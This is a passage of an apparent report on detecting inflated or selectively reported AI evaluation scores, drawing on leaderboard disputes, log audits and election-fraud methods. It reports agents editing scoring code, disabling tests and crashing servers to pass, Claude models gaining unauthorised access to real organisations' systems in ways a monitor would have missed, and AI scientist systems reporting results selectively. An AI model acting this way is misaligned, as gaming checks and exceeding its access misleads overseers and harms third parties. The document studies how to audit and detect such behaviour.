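The evidence is much stronger for some of these variants than for others. One called "kronus" named Meta 73 times, whereas "unicorn-engine-4" did so once. A model that another company had built from Meta's downloadable Llama models might also name Meta. But the sample probably missed some private tests. It contained six models from Cohere, while LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, counts nine over a slightly longer period in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

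The researchers' sample is a partial independent count, and it shows that many runs are missing from the published data. These are dropped runs, although a company can have good reasons to test several versions before choosing one.

### How much private testing can raise a score

The researchers first estimated the gain with a simulation. They created a family of variants with an average true score of 1,200, generated battles for up to 50 of them and recorded the highest score. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These figures conflict, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

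LMArena objects that the simulated scores come from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, which alone determines the size of the gain. The objection is sound, so the simulation shows that selection raises scores but not by how much. By the multipliers for the best of several evaluations, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires one of only 27 points.

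LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is roughly what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance typically moves a score by about six points. The best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. But companies normally test versions that differ, so the winner's lead can be larger.

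The researchers also tried private testing on the real leaderboard in March 2025, submitting the Cohere model Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap. Identical models would differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time. But this doesn't refute the experiment, because a company that publishes the higher score benefits from this chance variation and would gain about six points on average from two identical copies.

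In a second trial, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Choosing between different versions can therefore affect the score more than chance does.

LMArena also argues that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive after a model's release. For example, if luck in 3,000 private votes raised a variant's score by 11 points, combining them with 3,000 new votes would cut the error to about 5.5 points, and with 27,000 new votes it would be about one point. New votes don't remove the advantage of picking the version that this leaderboard's voters like best. LMArena considers that a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The researchers object that the leaderboard's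 prompts differ from commercial use and that only some companies knew about private testing.

Private testing also gives companies more of the leaderboard's prompts, and by training on them a company can raise its score without injecting or dropping runs. The researchers trained three versions of a small model on data of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the leaderboard. On ArenaHard, a test made from the leaderboard's prompts, these versions beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On a general knowledge test, the two versions trained on leaderboard data did slightly worse than the one trained without it. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the leaderboard itself could differ.

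### What changed on the leaderboard

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also promised to state this right explicitly in a future version of the policy, which suggests that the old version was unclear.

Arena (formerly LMArena) introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label marks the score of any model that competed anonymously before its release, until enough new votes have come in. Arena had first proposed such a label only for cases with more than ten variants in parallel. It also keeps a public list of retired models. The researchers had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list had only 47 entries.

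Arena did not adopt the researchers' main recommendation, which was to publish every variant's score and forbid withdrawals. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. An updated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. But once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

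Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public models. Some of the tested models later appeared under their own names, so fewer scores stayed private than the number of tests suggests.

The day before it introduced the label, Arena added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This is closer to election forensics than anything the researchers did, but it screens voters rather than laboratories.

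### The Llama 4 case

The model that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena for the launch of Llama 4, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the version that the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model optimised for human preference, and that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 battles for public review and also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

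If a reader takes Meta's LMArena score to describe the downloadable model, every run behind the score counts as injected, because the runs came from a different model. The battles were real, though, so their order, digits and spread could look normal. The decisive check is an independent evaluation of the downloadable model. LMArena complained about which model Meta had entered, and that complaint is not evidence that anyone altered votes.

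If a company wants a score before its model is officially available, Arena's policy now requires it to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if it learns that the two differ.

### What readers of logs have found

Selective reporting hides runs from the public. Reading logs reveals a different problem, runs with misleading scores. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agents' logs and compared their findings with other evaluators' reports.

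| Problem | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | An agent finds the answer in a blog post, or finds later code in the project's version history | Too high |
| Changed scoring code | An agent edits the evaluation code so that it always reports success | Too high |
| Grading error | A bug in the scoring of HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, lowered one model's result by 16% | Too low |
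| Environment fault | Errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations | Too low |
| Refusal | A model declines the task, and the grader records a failure | Too low |

All these runs are genuine and present in the log, so none were injected or dropped. Because the problems raise some scores and lower others, an auditor can't assume that correcting them would lower a laboratory's result.

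Hamin and Edelman counted shortcuts in the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models. In at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, the agent succeeded by looking up the answer online. In at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, the agent succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code, and in another 0.2% by disabling checks in the tests. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Agents were supposed to exploit a particular security flaw in a server, but some overloaded the server until it crashed.

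CAISI could not read every transcript by hand, so it used several AI models as reviewers and combined their verdicts, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It started with deliberately oversensitive reviewers, had people check the transcripts they flagged, and refined the instructions. The reviewers raised fewer false alarms when given the intended solution to each task.

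Evaluators then have to decide how to handle runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs succeed, 48 of them through cheating. The pass rate is 55.2% if the evaluator counts those 48 as failures and 58.0% (552 of 952) if the evaluator discards them. CAISI mentions both options. Discarding creates dropped runs, so an evaluator who does this should publish how many runs were discarded.

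Outsiders can make the same checks if they have the logs. After people discovered that agents could find solutions to SWE-bench tasks in the version history, community members used the published logs to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI had allowed internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and it learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had not. It could not have learned this from the scores alone.

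A statistical test might miss a loophole or a scoring bug even when the log is complete, because either can affect every repeat of a task. Reading transcripts can't show what happened in runs whose transcripts are missing from the log.

### Anthropic's search of its own archive

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, across three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

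Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. An outsider who received a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Published scores would not have helped an outsider find them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic reported that its first review had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Checking each run off a full list would have made the omission easier to notice.

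Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic had the models as well as the transcripts, so it could run experiments that an outsider with only a log could not. It restarted models from particular points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether their behaviour changed. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. After these experiments and other analyses, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

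In the experiments, Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the most worrying incident. Claude kept writing in that transcript that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. The wider search found this incident, but it also used Claude as a reviewer, so it may have missed others.

All these figures come from Anthropic's own accounts, and the company was looking for internet access, not for dropped runs or selected scores. The holder of a similar archive could check for those by counting how many times it had run each benchmark before publishing a score. Anthropic could probably do this, since it says it generally stores the records of its benchmark evaluations, but an outsider would need access to the archive.

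## Which tests need ground truth, and how to obtain it

An auditor outside the laboratory usually can't search its archive, so the tests they can use depend on what other information they have. A few tests need only the published score and a description of the evaluation. Others need only a log, but their results mean little until the auditor knows what unaltered logs look like.

### What each test needs

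| Test | What it detects | Needed to run it | Needed to trust a flag | Main honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score arithmetic | Scores that the stated number of runs cannot produce | Published score and number of runs | The exact scoring rule | Exclusions that nobody mentioned |
| Grid of tasks and repeats | Holes, duplicates and surplus runs | Log and stated design | Planned-run record | Crashes and retries |
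| Longest series, number of series | Blocks of injected runs | Log in its original order | Reference data (logs known to be honest) | Tasks grouped by difficulty |
| Shuffling within tasks | Periods of unusual success | Several repeats of each task, with times | Evidence that the model and settings stayed the same | A changed setting |
| Similar transcripts | Copied runs | Full transcripts | Reference data on normal similarity | Cached answers |
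| Last digits | Totals that someone made up | Often hundreds of totals | Reference data on honest totals | Small or clustered totals |
| Completed share against pass rate | Dropped failures | Planned-run record and many task groups | Reference data for each group | Timeouts on hard tasks |
| Spread between repeats | A repeat that someone altered | Totals of several repeats | Reference data for each task | An outage or a new model version |
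| Planned list against log | Deleted failures and unpublished evaluations | Planned-run record | Evidence that the list covers every evaluation | Crashes and cancelled runs |
| Repetition by an outsider | Any inflated score, if the gap is large enough | Access to the model and tasks | Identical model and settings | Chance, or a different model version |

Score arithmetic asks the least of the auditor, because an impossible score points to an error whatever other logs look like.

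Order tests need only a list of outcomes, but an untampered log can fail them by a wide margin if it lists easy tasks before hard ones. The auditor therefore has to find out how often the tests flag untampered logs.

Randomly deleting failures can leave a log that looks exactly like the log of a better model. If someone runs several evaluations and reports only the best, the reported log is genuine. To detect either practice, the auditor needs a record of the planned runs or an independent count of the runs performed.

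### How elections obtain a second record

FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* describes a parallel count in St Petersburg during the presidential election of March 2012. Observers and commission members held signed copies of the count from 269 stations, about 12% of the city's total. The preliminary estimate from these copies gave Vladimir Putin 50% of the vote, while the official figure was 65%. The stations issued the copies after they finished counting, so somebody must have changed the numbers later, at the commissions that add up the stations' results. In Moscow, the observers' count almost matched the official one.

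A parallel count doesn't detect ballot stuffing, because the signed copy of the results already includes the stuffed ballots. Similarly, a copy of an evaluation log that an outsider receives on the day the evaluation ends doesn't reveal runs injected before the copy was made.

Risk-limiting audits check the announced winner against the paper ballots. Auditors draw ballots at random until the evidence for the winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong winner.

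In a simple version with two candidates, the auditors start with 1. If the winner reportedly has 60% of the vote, they multiply it by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for each ballot for the loser. With a risk limit of 5%, they stop when the product reaches 20.

If the race was really a tie, 1.2 and 0.8 are equally likely and average 1, so drawing another ballot doesn't change the expected value of the product. The product then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the winner really has 60%, the audit takes about 150 ballots on average, even in an electorate of millions.

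The same calculation could support a claim that a model solves more than half of a set of tasks. But the method assumes the ballots are genuine. At Vlasikha, where the bags showed signs of tampering, an audit would have recounted the swapped ballots and confirmed the official winners. An audit of transcripts has the same weakness if they all come from the laboratory.

### Randomly placed observers in Moscow

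Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and colleagues measured fraud directly by comparing Moscow polling stations with and without observers during the December 2011 parliamentary election. They ran the experiment with Citizen Observer, an independent group that had trained more than 500 volunteers.

The researchers sorted the stations in each electoral district by official number and chose the first and every 25th one after it. This gave 185 stations, and the group had enough volunteers for 156 of them, or 4.9% of the city's 3,164 ordinary stations. Choosing every 25th station is not quite random, so the researchers checked the 2007 election and found that stations chosen in a similar way had not differed from the rest. The 29 stations without volunteers are a small weakness, since volunteers may have been easier to find for some neighbourhoods than others.

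By design, neither officials nor observers learned which stations were on the list until the last possible moment, according to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow*.

United Russia's share was 10.8 percentage points lower at the stations with observers, and turnout was 6.5 points lower. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in vote share. The shares at stations without observers clustered around 25% and 55%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 15 points, so the average of 156 stations would typically vary by only about 1.2 points. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by Election Updates, the party's true share in Moscow was 36% or less, compared with the official 47%.

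The true share could be lower because the observers didn't stop all the fraud. They reported no serious violations at 75 stations and serious ones at 43. At the other 38, they could not get a copy of the count, in some cases because officials had removed the observers. United Russia had 24.4% of the vote at the stations without major violations and 43.1% at those where observers had been unable to prevent fraud, according to preliminary figures in Zakharov's *2011 Russian legislative elections* (2012).

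If the clean stations represent the whole city, fraud added about 21 points to the party's result, or 1.09 million votes, instead of the 635,000 in the cautious estimate. FREE Policy Briefs calls the higher estimate less rigorous but more realistic. It is less rigorous because nobody assigned stations to the clean group at random. Officials may have cheated less where the party was already weak, and then its low share there would be a poor guide to its real support in the rest of Moscow.

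The experiment also offers a rare check on the spread tests. In December 2011, United Russia won a larger share of the vote at stations with higher turnout, which critics of such tests would attribute to differences between neighbourhoods. In March 2012, when many more observers watched the presidential election, the link between turnout and Putin's share disappeared. The neighbourhoods had hardly changed in three months, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the December pattern. The comparison is imperfect because Putin was usually more popular than his party and may have appealed to different voters.

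Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016), in *Election observer effects*, report a very different result from the same election. They randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities and found only small effects on turnout and on the ruling party's vote. There may have been less fraud in those cities, or the observers may have been less able to stop it. A small difference between observed and unobserved stations therefore doesn't show that the election was honest, though a large one is strong evidence of tampering.

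The design would suit AI evaluations. An outside recorder could capture a randomly chosen half of a laboratory's runs without telling the staff which half. If the captured runs had a significantly lower pass rate than the others, the two halves must have been treated differently, since random assignment would rule out differences in difficulty, apart from chance. But if the laboratory ran ten such evaluations and published only the best, the two halves would look alike, and the comparison would miss the selection.

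### Committing to a list of runs

A laboratory can fix its list of runs in advance without revealing it. Before the evaluation, it publishes a hash of the file containing the list, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that produces the same string, so when the laboratory publishes the file afterwards, anyone can recompute the string to check that the list is the original. If the list would be easy to guess, the laboratory adds a long random number to the file before computing the hash.

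The hash only shows that the list existed on a certain date. A laboratory could commit to ten lists and later reveal one, so commitments should be numbered in a public register, with a result required for each. The laboratory could also finish the evaluation first and then commit to those runs. To rule this out, an outsider could release a random number at the start, which the software would have to include in every request to the model. Every request in the log would then have to come after the number's release. A deadline for depositing the log would limit the time for further attempts, though a laboratory with enough computers could still run ten evaluations at once.

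Existing reporting systems mostly don't cover this step. Reuel and colleagues considered having their evaluation cards include commitments made before a run, but left those to separate preregistration systems. They feared that requiring unpublished information would discourage people from using the cards, as it had with earlier reporting tools. They did preregister the plan for their own review of evaluation research.

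### Outside records, rescoring and repetition

An outside provider's usage records can reveal evaluations that a laboratory left off its list. These records are less precise than a list of runs, because an agent may need five requests for one task and 200 for another. The requests may also come from ordinary development work, and a laboratory could keep runs out of the records by using a second account.

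In rescoring, the auditor regrades the raw transcripts, which catches false verdicts and faulty graders. If the original grader was an AI model, some verdicts will change by chance, so people should review the disagreements. Even careful rescoring will still count a convincing invented transcript as a success and leave out any transcript that was deleted.

Repeating the runs comes closest to an independent count. It can show that a score is too high, whether someone deleted failures, invented successes or published the best of ten evaluations, but not which of these happened. The auditor also has to know that the model is the one originally evaluated. The company might have replaced it since then, or might give the auditor a version that performs better.

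### Fixed numbers of runs in MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, already combines a fixed number of runs with reference data. It measures how quickly a computer system trains a specified model to a target quality. Training time depends partly on chance, so the rules fix how many runs a submission must contain. The result is the average time, excluding the fastest and slowest runs.

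The reference data are "reference convergence points", which record how much training the organisers' own version of the model needs to reach the target. A submission fails the check if it needs significantly less, because faster computers should shorten the time training takes without reducing the amount needed.

This check can catch some dropped runs. Suppose the reference data come from 20 runs, and a company also makes 20 but submits only the ten that needed the least training. A one-sided test at the 5% level would flag the submission about 70% of the time, even though all ten runs are genuine. Counting the runs would not reveal the selection, because the company submitted the required ten.

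MLPerf therefore shows in practice how reference data can expose selection, but only part of its method carries over to evaluation scores. The organisers know how much training the model should need because everyone trains the same model. When a laboratory evaluates a new model, nobody knows the correct pass rate beforehand. The method works better for scores that laboratories publish for older models or competitors' models, since other people have often tested these already.

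### How many records and runs to check

If 5% of the records in a long log are false, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all genuine is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. An auditor who checks 59 random records therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. At the same 5% rate, 55 records are enough in a log of 400 runs. If only 1% of the records in a long log are false, the auditor has to check 299.

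These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every false record. If half of the false records look genuine, the auditor needs to check 119 records instead of 59. The auditor has to draw the sample after the laboratory has handed over the log or committed to its contents. Otherwise the laboratory could repair just the sampled records. If there is a list of planned runs, the auditor should draw from that list, because a sample from the log can't include missing runs.

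Finding no false records among 59 does not rule out a small amount of tampering. If 5% of a log is invented successes and the genuine runs pass 60% of the time, the reported pass rate is 62%. If that 5% is instead failures changed to successes, the reported rate could be five points too high.

The same calculation shows how many unaltered logs an auditor needs before trusting an order test. If the test flags none of 59 logs known to be unaltered, the auditor can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 5% of such logs. By comparison, Vlasikha had only one polling station that appeared free of swapped ballots.

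Comparing two pass rates takes many more runs. In the earlier example, deleting 30% of the failures raised the pass rate from 60% to 68%. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs that the laboratory and the outside evaluator each need is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.68 × 0.32 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.08² ≈ 560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the laboratory's 68% comes from many thousands of runs, its chance variation is negligible, and about 275 outside runs are enough.

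Smaller gaps take far more runs to detect. Telling 62% from 60% takes about 9,300 runs on each side, which may be too many for an auditor who suspects that a laboratory published the best of ten evaluations. Using the same tasks on both sides can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In the earlier example with 500 tasks, the model has an even chance of passing 120 of them and always gets the same result on each of the others, so its score varies much less than the formula assumes. For such a model, about 150 runs on each side would be enough to detect an eight-point gap.

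### Finding selective reporting with and without logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measures how much logs help an auditor detect selective reporting by two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. These systems design experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Such a system may try several methods on the test data and report only the one with the best score.

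To see whether this happens, the researchers gave each system five candidate projects to choose from. Normally the candidate with the best training results also had the best test results. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate in training had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0% before the reversal. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10% of trials, up from 1%.

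The researchers then used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor. For each of four problems, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem. They gave it only the finished paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

| Selective reporting | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 70% |
| Affected projects that the auditor flagged | 32% | 67% |
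| False alarms | 25% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. Adding the logs and code more than doubled the share of affected projects it caught, with hardly any more false alarms. The study reports a p-value below 10^-7 for all four problems. The numbers for selective reporting alone correspond to a p-value of about 0.001, which is still strong evidence that the extra material helps.

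A false alarm rate of 27% is too high to justify an accusation. If 10% of projects reported their results selectively, only about 22% of the flagged projects would have done so, even with the logs. A human reader could use the flags to decide where to look first. Newer AI models would probably do better.

The logs in this study also included the discarded experiments, which a dishonest laboratory could delete from its logs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work for misuse that never appears in the logs. An auditor who receives only the log of the winning experiment is in nearly the same position as one who has only the paper.

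### The access that outside evaluators received in 2026

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could bring an auditor much closer to the complete record, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. The journalist Сизов quotes the publication terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer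 data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms are stronger than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had read only the internal version of the risk report, so they could not check it against the underlying records.

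METR's next assessment was much more extensive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, work equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

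The access let METR compare a public statement with the private evidence for it. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that number, but readers could not have told from the statement how close the number was to 2.

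Readers still can't check most of METR's own evidence. METR writes in the opening note of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

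OpenAI grants narrower access. Its pilot programme involves Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the limits they faced. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

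Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, examine selected alignment evaluations and read a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. It can also ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

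None of this is an independent count of the runs behind a published score. METR worked largely from data that Anthropic produced, and Transluce will read evaluations and transcripts from OpenAI's own records. These evaluators can notice contradictions that outsiders can't, but they can't see a run that never entered the company's records or that someone removed before they arrived.

Transluce may also run some of its own evaluations on the models it can use. If OpenAI supplied the same model, Transluce could repeat a published benchmark with the original settings and produce an independent count for that score. METR might be able to use its access at Anthropic to search for unpublished evaluations, but its task so far has been to assess risks and the pace of research.

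A small addition would make these agreements more useful for checking scores. The laboratory would give the evaluators a complete list of its evaluations of a model, and the evaluators would draw 59 runs at random and compare the original records with an outside provider's. Transluce's published terms don't mention such a list.
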